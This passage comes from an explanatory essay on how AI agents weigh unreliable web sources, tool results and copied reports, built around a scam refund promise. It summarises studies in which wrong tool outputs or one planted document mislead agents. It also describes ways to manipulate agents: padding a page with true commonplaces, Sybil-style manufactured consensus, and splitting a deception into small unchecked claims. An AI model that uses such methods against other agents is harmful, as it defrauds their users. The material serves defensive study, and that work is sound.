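If an unreliable source answers as if by flipping a fair coin, its claim should raise the agent's trust in it when the claim was more likely than not to be true, and lower that trust when the claim was less likely than not. But an unreliable seller will nearly always claim to be licensed, so this claim shouldn't raise the agent's trust unless the prior probability of a licence was even higher than the probability that an unreliable seller would claim one. A second model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows every degree of reliability, including sources that are wrong more often than chance.

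People do something like this without prompting. Collins and colleagues showed volunteers unexpected claims, such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", or expected ones, such as the same sentence with "plenty to drink" instead of "valium". They attributed each claim to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. The volunteers adjusted their belief in the claim based on who made it, and also their trust in the speaker based on how expected the claim was.

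The agent has to make the two adjustments together. Suppose the seller's page contains both the refund promise and the statement about credit cards. If the agent uses a single calculation over both, the refund gets a probability of 0.09 regardless of their order. Suppose instead that it updates after reading each one and keeps only its latest trust in the site and its latest belief in each claim. It still gets 0.09 if it reads about the credit cards first, but it gets 0.06 if it reads the promise first, because it doesn't reconsider the promise after its trust in the site has recovered.

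The joint calculation is correct for the model but easy to exploit. If the page adds ten commonplace statements, each of which the agent already thought 90% likely, the probability of the refund rises from 0.06 to 0.94. In the model, an unreliable source answers by tossing coins and is very unlikely to get ten things right, so the added statements are strong evidence that the site is reliable, and a reliable site is never wrong. A real scammer gets its address, its opening hours and the airport codes right and lies about the refund, which a model with one reliability for all subjects can't represent.

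### Truth discovery and its circularity

Researchers who combine large databases have the same problem with many more sources, which contradict each other on thousands of facts. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) reviews their methods, which estimate the facts and each source's reliability together. A simple version starts by giving every source equal weight and taking a vote on each question. It then gives more weight to sources that agreed with the winning answers and less to the others, and repeats the vote and the reweighting until the answers stop changing.

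This can go badly wrong because the algorithm scores sources against answers it took from those same sources. Suppose five sites disagree about ten facts. One scammer runs three of the sites, which always give the same false answers, and the other two are honest and correct. The scammer's sites win the first vote on every question by three to two. The algorithm then scores them ten out of ten and the honest sites zero, so the honest sites have no weight in the next vote.

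An agent that listens to only one source can come to trust it more because its reports match beliefs the agent got from it. In simulations of the Bovens–Hartmann and Olsson–Angere models, an agent received ten reports from one source and revised its trust after each. If it began with mild trust and an open mind about the claim, it could not discover that the source was a consistent liar. Each lie made the next one more believable, which increased the agent's trust in the source. On average, the agents were barely more accurate than one that never changed its trust. Telling them in advance how often claims of that kind are true improved their estimates of the source's reliability a good deal, but improved their beliefs about the claim less.

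An agent can avoid this circular reasoning only with information it gets independently of the sources it is judging. In the example of the five sites, suppose that the regulator's register settles two of the ten disputed facts. The honest sites get both right and the scammer's sites get both wrong. If the agent weights the sites by their scores on these two facts, the honest sites also win the votes on the other eight. Records of past outcomes can provide such information too. If the agent can find out which sellers promised a refund last year and which customers were paid, it can estimate both numbers in the likelihood ratio without relying on its opinion of anyone's honesty.

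To judge a source's reliability, an agent should check facts that resemble the claim at stake. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a move in the party game Werewolf in which one wolf accuses its partner. The accusation is true, the village votes the partner out, and everyone trusts the accuser. A seller could likewise pay ten small refunds in full to gain trust before keeping the money from a thousand large ones, so its record on small refunds is weak evidence about how it will handle large ones.

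### Independent reports and copies

A second source that also reports the refund may add as much evidence as the first, or none. Two reports are independent in the relevant sense if, once we know whether p is true, learning of one report doesn't change how likely the other is. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, so two reports with a ratio of 18 each have a combined ratio of 324 and raise the probability of p from 0.02 to 0.87.

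In general, the ratio for the second report has to take the first into account:

P(second report | first report, p) / P(second report | first report, ¬p)

If the second site always copies the first, both of these chances are 1, and so is their ratio. Three copies of one report therefore leave the probability at 0.27. An agent that counts them as three independent reports uses a ratio of 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832 and arrives at a probability of 0.99 for a claim that is probably false.

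Much of what an agent reads lies between these extremes. Two journalists may start from the same press release, and each may phone a different customer. For measurements with normally distributed errors, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite an older result that k sources are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, three sources are worth one and a half. A thousand are worth just under two, and no number of them will ever be worth more than two.

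Shao and colleagues worked out the equivalent for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. They varied how strongly three reports from one source depend on each other, and calculated how much evidence the reports provide when all three agree. The last column below applies their figures to a claim with a starting probability of 0.5.

| Dependence between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability of the claim |
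|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 0.65 |

Even mild dependence between reports removes much of the benefit of having more of them. The common advice to count each source once is exactly right only when a source's extra reports are copies, and in all other cases it discards evidence. When Shao and colleagues gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in cases where reports from the same source erred independently, both models followed it and ended up further from the correct probability.

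Independent reports can make an odd claim more credible than an ordinary one. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens and Hartmann's book, discusses this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two customers who have never met are each as likely to be reliable as not. If both say that they got some money back, and the agent had given this a probability of 0.5, its belief rises to 0.9. If both say that they got exactly £87, and the agent had thought a hundred amounts equally likely, its belief in that amount rises from 0.01 to 0.99, because two people who make up figures will rarely make up the same one. After only one report, the £87 claim is the less credible of the two, at about 0.5 compared with 0.75 for "some money". The effect depends on the customers not having spoken to each other or read the same page, since an odd detail is as easy to copy as an ordinary one.

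### Tracing reports to a common origin

To work out how many independent reports it has, the agent can check how each page's author could know the claim. Links, credit lines, quotations and identical paragraphs may point to an earlier page, and the agent can follow these back until it reaches someone who claims first-hand knowledge. It then groups the pages by origin and uses a likelihood ratio that fits each origin. Ten news sites that all rely on the seller's press release count as one report by the seller. If one of those sites also phoned some customers, the agent should count what it learned from them as a separate report. Differences in wording prove little about independence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that outlets can word a story differently without having reported it independently.

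Many pages don't cite anything, so the best clue that one copied another is the mistakes they share. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes Bayesian models that detect copying by analysing the values that sources have in common. Suppose two sites each get 10% of departure times wrong, and a wrong time is equally likely to be any of a hundred. The chance that both give the same wrong time for a flight is 1 in 10,000 if they work independently and 1 in 10 if one copies the other, so a shared mistake is a thousand times more probable under copying. A shared correct time is only about 1.1 times more probable, because two independent sites would usually both be right anyway. It would take more than sixty shared correct times to give as much evidence of copying as one shared mistake.

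By the same reasoning, the method fails when sites copy from a good source, because they have hardly any mistakes to share. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* acknowledges this limit. Looking for direct copying between pairs of sites can also miss cases where both copied a third site, or where one copied the other through intermediate sites. On social media, a record of who follows and reposts whom can reveal some of these indirect links.

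Detecting copying from shared mistakes is also circular, because the agent must already know which answers are wrong. The survey describes algorithms that handle this by alternating between estimating which answers are true and estimating which sites copy. In the example of the five sites, a first vote would mark the scammer's answers as correct and the two honest sites' answers as shared mistakes, so the honest sites would look like the copiers. The two facts from the regulator's register would help here too.

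### When the origin is hidden

If the agent can't tell whether a second report is a copy, it can average over the possibilities. Let c be the chance that the second site copies the first and would have done so whether or not p is true. The ratio for the second report is then

[c + (1 − c) × 0.9] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.05]

With no chance of copying, this is 18. A 10% chance cuts it to about 6.3, and an even chance to about 1.8.

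| What the agent has read | Combined ratio | Probability of the refund |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 18 | 0.27 |
| Two independent reports | 324 | 0.87 |
| Two reports, with a 10% chance that the second is a copy | 113 | 0.70 |
| Two reports, with a 50% chance that the second is a copy | 33 | 0.40 |
| Three copies of one report | 18 | 0.27 |
| Three copies, counted as independent | 5,832 | 0.99 |

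Even a small suspicion of copying makes a second report much weaker evidence, because an independent site gives a false report only 5% of the time and a modest chance of copying raises that rate a lot. The agent has to be almost sure that the second report is independent to get its full benefit.

Engineers who combine readings from several sensors often don't know how much the sensors' errors overlap, so they have conservative rules for such cases. Some of these rules are idempotent, meaning that combining a report with itself gives back the same report. An agent that follows such a rule would treat all reports of unknown origin as one and stay at 0.27, even when the reports are independent and justify 0.99. Developers can set a similar limit in an agent's software on how far pages of unknown origin may move a belief.

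Other AI agents can also be copies in this sense. Three agents that use the same model, search the same documents or rely on the same tool can make the same mistake for the same reason. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, they may supply much less independent information than three independent sources would.

The formula with c assumes that copying is equally likely whether p is true or false, which fails if someone is creating agreement on purpose. Li and colleagues call this manufactured consensus and connect it with the Sybil problem in computer security, in which one party poses as many. Suppose a second site praises the refund within a week for 30% of sellers who really offer one, because few customers bother to write, and for 80% of scammers who promise one, because they build the site themselves. The second site then has a ratio of 0.3/0.8, or about 0.4, so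 the agent should trust the promise less after finding it. A report the seller could not have produced, such as a bank's record of refunds reaching customers' accounts, would be stronger evidence.

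## When a claim is well enough supported to accept

After reading the seller's promise, the agent gives the 90% refund a probability of about 0.27. That might be high enough to mention the offer to the user but far too low to justify paying £100.

### Belief and acceptance

A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while she argues his case, even if the evidence has convinced her that he is guilty. Soter uses this example in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* to distinguish acceptance from belief. To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in deciding what to do. The lawyer can choose to do this for professional reasons and stop when she has brunch with friends, but she can't choose her beliefs that way, because they form more or less automatically in response to evidence.

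The distinction comes mainly from the philosophers L. J. Cohen and Michael Bratman. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), Bratman argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that accepting a claim in this way is more than supposing or pretending it is true. For example, an agent might give a probability of only 0.73 to the claim that no refund will come, but still plan a user's budget on that premise because running out of money abroad would be worse than having £90 to spare. The agent has no reason to use that premise when the user asks which sellers offer refunds.

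Soter uses "acceptance" only for premises that a person doesn't believe, while Cohen also uses it for premises that the person does believe. Cohen's use suits agents better because an agent may treat a web page's claim as true with or without good evidence for it.

Full belief is different from both acceptance and a degree of belief such as 0.27. Someone who fully believes p doesn't doubt it and, at least for now, treats it as certain. One reason for an agent to keep full beliefs is that they are quicker to use than probabilities, though some philosophers think they are superfluous once an agent has probabilities. In a theory by Lin and Kelly, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes, people use slow, precise probabilities for decisions like planning a retirement, and quick full beliefs for grocery shopping. An agent with thousands of notes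 has a similar reason to treat most of them as true.

### Believing whatever passes a threshold

The simplest way to get full beliefs from probabilities is to believe a claim p whenever its probability exceeds some threshold t. Henry Kyburg proposed this in 1961. Philosophers now call it the Lockean thesis, although John Locke never proposed such a threshold.

The probability threshold for accepting a claim has to be below 1. A person can fully believe that Millard Fillmore was the 13th US president and still refuse a bet that pays a dollar if he was and costs a million if he wasn't. Bayes' rule also never lowers a probability of 1, so an agent with a threshold of 1 could never change its mind about anything it believed.

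But with any threshold below 1, an agent can believe two claims without believing their conjunction. Suppose t is 0.95 and the two claims are "the seller is licensed" and "the fare on the page is current". If each has a probability of 0.96 and their conjunction has a probability of 0.94, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent believes each claim but not the conjunction. An AGM belief set that contained both claims would have to contain their conjunction too.

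Raising t doesn't help. Suppose an airline gives a free flight to one of its 1,000 passengers, chosen at random. Each passenger has a 0.999 chance of losing, so an agent with t at 0.99 believes of each one that they will lose. It also believes that somebody will win. A larger draw produces the same result for any higher threshold below 1. Kyburg concluded that a rational person need not believe the conjunction of all their beliefs.

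The problem gets worse as an agent chains more claims together. The table shows the probability that all of an agent's accepted claims are true if each has a probability of 0.96 and their errors are independent.

| Accepted claims | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.13 |

The figures are higher if the claims tend to be true or false together, but they can also be lower. If no two of ten claims are ever false at the same time, the probability that all ten are true is 0.60.

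An agent that writes each accepted claim in its notes as a plain sentence loses track of how uncertain the claim is. By step thirty, its plan may depend on twenty notes that each passed the threshold, but at least one of them is probably false. Kyburg's answer suggests that the agent can keep its twenty separate beliefs but should work out how probable they are together before acting on all of them.

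An agent with a threshold can also lose a belief when it learns something that doesn't contradict it. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to Alice owning the Ford in the office car park, 0.3 to Bob owning it, and 0.1 to nobody in the office owning it. With t at 0.8, it believes that Alice or Bob owns the car. If it then learns that Alice doesn't, the probability that Alice or Bob owns it falls to 0.75, and the agent drops the belief. The AGM postulate of vacuity forbids this, since what the agent learned was consistent with everything it believed. The postulate seems too strict here, because most of the belief's probability came from the possibility that Alice owned the car.

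### Leitgeb's stability criterion

Hannes Leitgeb proposes a rule under which everything an agent believes has high probability, and an agent that believes two claims also believes their conjunction. The agent may rule out a set of possible worlds only if each remaining world is more probable than all the excluded worlds combined. It then fully believes whatever is true in every remaining world.

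The claims about the licence and the fare, a and b, can each be true or false, so there are four possible worlds. The world where both are true has a probability of 0.94, and the other three have 0.02 each. Since 0.94 is more than the other three's combined 0.06, the agent may rule them out and believe a, b and "a and b". These beliefs are also stable, meaning that each stays more probable than not if the agent learns something compatible with its beliefs.

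The drawback is that the agent's beliefs depend on how it divides up the possibilities. Suppose the regulator has confirmed the refund scheme, which raised the probability of a refund to 0.91. If the agent considers only whether the seller will pay, it may believe that the seller will, because 0.91 is more than 0.09. But if it asks on which of the next thirty days the money will arrive, if at all, and finds every day equally likely, each day has a probability of about 0.03, which is less than the 0.09 for no refund. The agent can't rule out "no refund", so it no longer believes that the seller will pay, although it has learned nothing new about the seller. A page that sets out the options for the agent could therefore change the agent's beliefs without giving it any evidence.

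Critics have found cases where the criterion seems far too cautious. A doctor thinks her patient has a one in two chance of surviving exactly one month, a one in four chance of surviving exactly two, and so on, halving each time. She is more than 99.9% sure he will die within the year, yet the criterion doesn't allow her to believe that or anything else about how long he has left. If she becomes slightly more confident that he will die in the first month, and less confident about the third, the criterion may allow her to believe he will be dead within two. The criterion can also be too permissive. If an agent gives one possible world a probability of 0.51 and 49 others 0.01 each, the criterion may allow it to fully believe that it is in the first world.

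*A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević, 2025) accepts that what a person should believe can depend on the question. Suppose a marble is drawn at random from an urn with 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. Someone asked what colour it is may reasonably say "I think it's blue", but if asked whether it is blue or not, the same person should say "I think it isn't". This is belief in a weak sense, close to a best guess, and an agent should check the odds before spending its user's money on the basis of such a belief.

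Lin and Kelly proved that if an agent revises its full beliefs by AGM and its probabilities by Bayes' rule, no sensible rule for turning probabilities into full beliefs will always keep the two matched. An agent that stores both should probably keep the probabilities as its master record and work out its full beliefs from them.

The philosopher Lara Buchak doubts that probabilities alone can determine what to believe. If a bus hits a parked car at night and 90% of local buses are blue, the bus was probably blue. If half the buses are blue and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports a blue one, the probability is the same, but Buchak thinks that only the witness's report justifies full belief. Courts likewise don't convict on statistics alone. But an agent that buys a ticket based on either kind of evidence has the same one in ten chance of being wrong, and its user loses the same amount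 if it is.

### Setting the threshold by what is at stake

Neither a fixed t nor Leitgeb's criterion takes account of what a mistake would cost. Let G be what the user gains if the agent acts on p and p is true, and L what the user loses if the agent acts on p and p is false, both compared with not acting. The average result of acting is

P(p) × G − (1 − P(p)) × L

This is above zero when

P(p) > L / (L + G)

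A fixed threshold of 0.95 is right only if being wrong costs 19 times as much as being right gains.

Suppose a rival sells the seat for £20, and a seller who doesn't pay the refund doesn't send a ticket either. If the promise is true, the £100 ticket costs £10 after the refund, which is £10 less than the rival's. If it is false, the user loses £100 and still has to buy the rival's ticket. Paying is justified only if the probability that the promise is true exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91, so a probability of 0.27 is too low.

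| Situation | G | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival charges £20, and a seller who pays no refund sends no ticket | £10 | £100 | 0.91 |
| The rival charges £80, and a seller who pays no refund sends no ticket | £70 | £100 | 0.59 |
| The rival charges £80, and the ticket is valid either way | £70 | £20 | 0.22 |

In the last row, a probability of 0.27 is enough to justify buying the ticket. The refund promise is probably false, but on average the ticket costs about £76, which is less than the rival's £80. An agent can take this bet without accepting p. It shouldn't plan the user's budget around the £90 refund, though, and it should tell the user that the refund is doubtful.

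The 0.27 depends, though, on an estimate that 5% of sellers who don't pay refunds promise them anyway. If the true figure is 7%, the probability falls to 0.21 and the agent should buy from the rival. When a small change in a guessed number would reverse the decision, the agent has good reason to look for more evidence before it pays.

### When a claim is worth checking

In the earlier case, where G is £10 and L is £100, the agent declines the offer and gains nothing if it doesn't check whether the seller pays refunds. If it could find out for certain, it would have a 27% chance of learning that the refund is real, and would then buy the ticket and gain £10. Using the unrounded probability, checking is worth £2.69 on average, so the agent should check if the money and time it takes are worth less than that.

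A perfect check is worth P(p) × G when P(p) is below the threshold, because it may reveal a gain the agent would have missed. It is worth (1 − P(p)) × L when P(p) is above the threshold, because it may prevent a loss. Its value is highest at the threshold, where it is £9.09 in this case.

Real checks are imperfect, and a check that can't change the agent's decision is worth nothing. The regulator confirms half of genuine schemes and one in a thousand bogus ones. A confirmation would raise the probability well above 0.91, so looking for one is worth about £1.27. Finding the same promise on a second, independent site would raise the probability only to 0.87. The agent would still decline, so checking that site alone has no value. Checking two such sites is worth about £1.99, because the probability rises to 0.99 if both promise the refund. An agent that valued each check separately would look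 at neither site.

### Losses that can't be undone

L depends on whether the agent can reverse what it does. If it can cancel the booking for £2 once it discovers that the seller is a fraud, L is £2, and the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.17. The agent can then book at a probability of 0.27 and find out afterwards whether the seller is a fraud.

If the payment is final, the formula can make the agent pay too soon, because it compares paying now with never paying and leaves out the option to wait. Suppose the probability of a refund is 0.95, which is above the threshold. Paying now is worth £4.50 on average. If the agent can get a free and perfect check tomorrow, waiting is worth £9.50 on average, so it should wait unless the delay costs more than £5. A dishonest seller has a reason to say that the offer ends in ten minutes, so the agent should treat that deadline as an unverified claim too.

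Some losses are so large that the calculation stops being useful. If acting on a false claim could cost £100,000 and acting on a true one would gain £10, the threshold is 0.9999. An agent that estimates probabilities from a rough impression of similar websites can't tell 0.9999 from 0.999, and it may misread more than one page in ten thousand. Requiring a person's approval for such actions is safer, however confident the agent is.

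### Safe to report, risky to act on

Now suppose the user wants only a list of interesting offers. A genuine offer is worth £1 to the user, and a false one wastes 10p of their time. The threshold is 0.09, so the agent can include the refund offer at 0.27. It should still write "the seller promises a 90% refund", which it knows to be true, rather than "the seller refunds 90%", which is probably false.

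That wording matters if somebody else relies on the list. A second agent that reads "the seller refunds 90%" may pay £100 because of it, although the claim needed a probability of only 0.09 to be listed and needs 0.91 to justify the payment. An agent should therefore decide again whether to accept a claim before using it for a new purpose, whether it accepted the claim earlier or received it from another agent.

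### Claims too small to check

An attacker can exploit an agent that checks claims only when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs £1, and the agent sees an offer with a gain (G) of £5 if it is genuine and a loss (L) of £15 if it is false. Offers of this kind have been genuine 95% of the time, which is above the acceptance threshold of 0.75. A check would save an expected 75p (5% of £15), less than its £1 cost, so the agent accepts the offer unchecked. If a scammer makes a hundred such offers, all false, the agent follows its rule each time and loses £1,500.

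The calculation was wrong because it treated each offer separately and used a false-offer rate of about five in a hundred. If the agent can see that all hundred offers come from one seller, it can check that seller once, before the first purchase. That check is worth up to £75 because it covers all hundred offers. The scammer can use a hundred names to avoid this, but the agent can also check a random 5% of small claims, whether or not each check pays for itself. The chance that none of a hundred false offers is checked is then about 0.6%, and the checks cost about £5 in total. The first offer found to be false also gives the agent a reason to trust the rest less.

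The attacker can instead divide one large deception into many small claims. The seller's page might give a company number, a founding date, an office address and the name of a bank. Little seems to depend on any one of these, so an agent that ranks claims by their separate stakes, much as fact-checkers decide which claims to look into first, may check none of them, even though together they persuade it to pay. The agent should treat the £100 as the stake for the whole payment and check the claims the payment depends on.

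### Whether stakes should change beliefs

Some philosophers think the stakes determine how much evidence an agent needs to believe a claim, as well as to act on it. The usual objection is that the stakes are not evidence about whether the claim is true. If the seller raises its fare from £10 to £100, the agent has more to lose, but the higher fare may not be evidence about whether this seller keeps its promises. It would be odd for the agent to believe the promise of a refund at £10 and stop believing it at £100.

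The reply is that the stakes should affect whether the agent accepts p, but not the probability it assigns to p. The agent's degree of belief is 0.27 whether it is making a list or a payment, and only its willingness to use p as a premise changes. Bradley (2023) reaches a similar division by a different route in *Reasons for Belief in Context*. He argues that reasons for belief are relative to a goal. Epistemic reasons are relative to the goal of believing truly, and practical reasons to the goal of satisfying one's desires, so the two sides no longer disagree once they specify which goal they mean.

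This reply is harder to make under the working definition, which counts as belief whatever an agent relies on in its answers and actions. An agent that relies on p when it lists offers but not when it pays would seem both to believe p and not to believe it. But relying on p in a single decision shows only that the agent accepted p for that purpose. We can infer its degree of belief from the pattern of its decisions at different stakes, which is roughly how Smolin and Wilder measured it in language models.

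Keeping acceptance separate from belief takes some effort. In Soter's account, a person who accepts something she doesn't believe has to stop her real belief from affecting her reasoning as it usually would. A plain agent loop has no mechanism for keeping the two separate. If the agent writes "assume the refund will arrive" while comparing fares, that sentence stays in its context, and the agent may treat the assumption as a fact several steps later.

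## What current agents do with wrong and conflicting evidence

An agent can make two opposite mistakes when it reads something that conflicts with its beliefs. It can accept the new claim too readily, for example by believing the refund promise and paying £100. It can also reject a good correction, for example by still believing the seller is licensed after finding that the seller isn't on the regulator's register. Making an agent more sceptical should reduce the first mistake but can increase the second.

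Many experiments can detect either an agent's tendency to believe false information or its tendency to reject true corrections, but not both. An agent that ignores everything it reads will get full marks if researchers show it only false pages, as will one that believes everything if they show it only true corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes a test that covers both tendencies. A model answers a question and then receives either a pressure message or an evidence message. A pressure message, such as "are you sure?", challenges the answer without adding information, so the model has no good reason to change it. An evidence message adds something relevant, such as a reference note. If a model changes its answer equally often after both kinds of message, it isn't distinguishing evidence from pressure, however cautious it seems overall.

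### When a tool is worse than no tool

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, ran the same agent, with the same prompt, loop and eight-step limit, using tools that returned the right evidence, the wrong evidence or none. Most of the tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 100, how much the wording of the agent's answer overlaps with that of the correct one. The researchers also tried FEVER, where the agent judges whether evidence supports a claim, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a calculator as the tool.

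| Test | Model | Right results | No results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA (F1) | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K (% correct) | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The researchers call this pattern value inversion. A tool helps the agent when it is reliable, but when it is unreliable, the agent does worse than it would with no evidence. The design can also detect the opposite failure, because an agent that refused every tool result would score about the same in all three columns. These agents clearly use good results, but they can't ignore bad ones and fall back on what they already know.

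The scores also give a rough estimate of how unreliable a tool can be before an agent should stop using it. If a share x of runs get only wrong results, Qwen2.5-7B averages 44.8 − 40.1x on HotpotQA, which falls below its score without the tool, 22.3, once x passes 0.56. For GPT-4o the limit is only 0.21, because it can already answer many of the questions without the tool, so wrong results can do more harm.

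False beliefs probably don't explain all of the damage. The wrong search results were genuine paragraphs about other subjects, and GPT-4o used 7.81 of its eight steps on average, so it seems to have spent most of these runs searching without success. Two variations are closer to the refund page. In one, searches returned only related but unhelpful pages, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still far below the 22.3 it scored with nothing. In the other, the calculator gave wrong numbers, typically off by about 10%, and repeated the same wrong number if the agent asked again.

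Simple repairs did little. Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable helped modestly. Another repair was to repeat each query and reject results that didn't agree. Under heavy corruption, this check caught nearly all the bad results for Qwen2.5-7B, but the score rose only a little because the agent then had to answer from memory. The check lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B, which can answer very little from memory. Hedging didn't protect the agent either. Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when it hedged more in its first step.

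All of these models date from 2024, and the GPT-4o and calculator tests used only 100 questions each.

### One bad result among good ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports much more encouraging results. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered a HotpotQA question correctly, corrupted one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue without altering any later tool results. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of corruption. The agent still gave the right answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged.

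In 54.8% of the judged runs, or about five in eight of the successful ones, the agent succeeded without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. This silent recovery is hard to interpret, because the agent may have believed the bad result and later dropped it, or may never have relied on it. Either way, the user gets no warning about the tool. If the agent had already saved the false claim in its notes, nothing in the run would prompt it to delete the claim.

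GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but they usually didn't notice when fluent evidence was wrong. Neither model is recent, and every run used a question the agent had already shown it could answer.

The two studies disagree much less than it seems from their headline numbers, because one corrupted every search and the other corrupted a single result. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues corrupted only the first search instead of every one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, which is 87% of its score with clean results. A simple classifier they had trained to predict from the first step whether a run would fail did fairly well when the corruption persisted, but no better than guessing when later searches were clean.

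Recovery of this kind doesn't show that an agent has good judgement. An agent that believed whatever page it read last would also recover when good results followed a bad one, and would fail when every result was bad. The Success postulate creates the same last-page problem for AGM revision. Neither study rules out this behaviour in its agents. To do so, researchers would have to put the bad result last.

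Some evidence also suggests that a single early error can do lasting harm. In another of Zhang, Wan and colleagues' tests, corrupting only the first search caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B, whereas GPT-4o was mostly unaffected and failed only when the corruption continued. This is hard to reconcile with the 39.1 figure. The results may differ because the agent saw different wrong pages.

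### Noticing the error

An agent that gives a wrong answer may have missed the problem, or it may have noticed the problem and been unable to work around it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured these separately in 1,920 trials of tasks such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, exactly one tool call went wrong. Some faults produced an explicit error message, such as a timeout, and others returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing.

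Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. The second figure is less impressive given that agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no introduced fault. Some of those reports were fair, since the tools also produce errors of their own.

Three of the six models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Kraishan compared each one with a sibling model that doesn't do this. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their plans 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally well. Telling the agent in the prompt to check every result did not change how often it noticed faults.

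A language model judged whether the agent had noticed the fault, and it agreed with a human on 85.9% of the trials both had coded. The recovery figures are less informative about wrong values than about other faults, because only the returned value was false. The underlying booking or file was correct, so an agent could miss the error and still finish the task. The models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, were newer than GPT-4o but not the newest.

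### One false document in 2026

*DRNOISE* (2026) suggests that a single misleading document can sharply reduce a research agent's accuracy, even when the agent uses a strong model. It tests agents on questions they can answer from accurate documents, then adds one misleading document. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% correct to 15.7%, and MiMo v2.5 from 82.0% to 1.0%. DeepSeek V4 Flash also fell to 1.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best with the misleading document added, at 26.0%.

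Most of the agents' new errors repeated the document's false value. GPT-5.4 switched to that value on 80.4% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and MiMo v2.5 did so on 96.3%, although the two models had almost the same accuracy on clean evidence. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash switched on 72.6%. Accuracy also fell for a different agent design, from 70.0% to 22.0%.

A false document evidently differs from a single bad tool result because it stays in the collection, where a later search can find it again. It also gives a specific competing answer, and agents in the ICML study usually missed wrong evidence when it was fluent. The test detects only whether an agent accepts too much, since the added document is always wrong and an agent that ignored it would do well. A later section covers attackers who plant such documents.

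### Statistics that can't be true

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studied how a source's presentation affects whether agents accept its claims. Six models were given a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others. It gave only a number, described a sensible method, or added statistics to that description. In some trials the statistics were impossible.

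In one trial, an analyst put customer retention at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. A real interval would be about four points wide with a sample of 2,400, the researchers' example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "something seems off" and then estimated retention at 52% to 55%.

The researchers measured a source's pull as

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

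where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the dissenting source's and c is the average of the others. A model that follows the majority scores 0 and one that follows the dissenter scores 1. An estimate of 55% in this example gives (55 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.82.

A bare claim from a lone dissenter had little pull, as did technical jargon that didn't fit the subject, but a plausible method had a lot. Adding valid statistics to the method increased the pull further, and adding impossible statistics instead produced about 74% of that increase. For Claude Opus 4.5, the pull was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones.

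When asked for a statistical review of a claim shown on its own, all six models nearly always spotted that the interval was too narrow. In the thread, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15% of trials, and in about two-thirds of those it still endorsed the source. So the models could check the interval but mostly didn't. This explanation fits less well for a marketing example with an impossible p-value, which no model identified more than 23% of the time even in isolation.

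Because the design pairs impossible statistics with valid ones, it can also show when a remedy causes too much doubt. The most detailed prompt listed the exact checks to make. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce only blanket scepticism, but in their results two of the models distinguished somewhat between impossible and valid statistics. With the checklist, Opus 4.5's trust fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's fell by 0.22 and 0.04, although both models had been told what to look for. Sonnet 4.5 fits the researchers' conclusion better, with drops of 0.45 and 0.30.

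### Majorities and official sources

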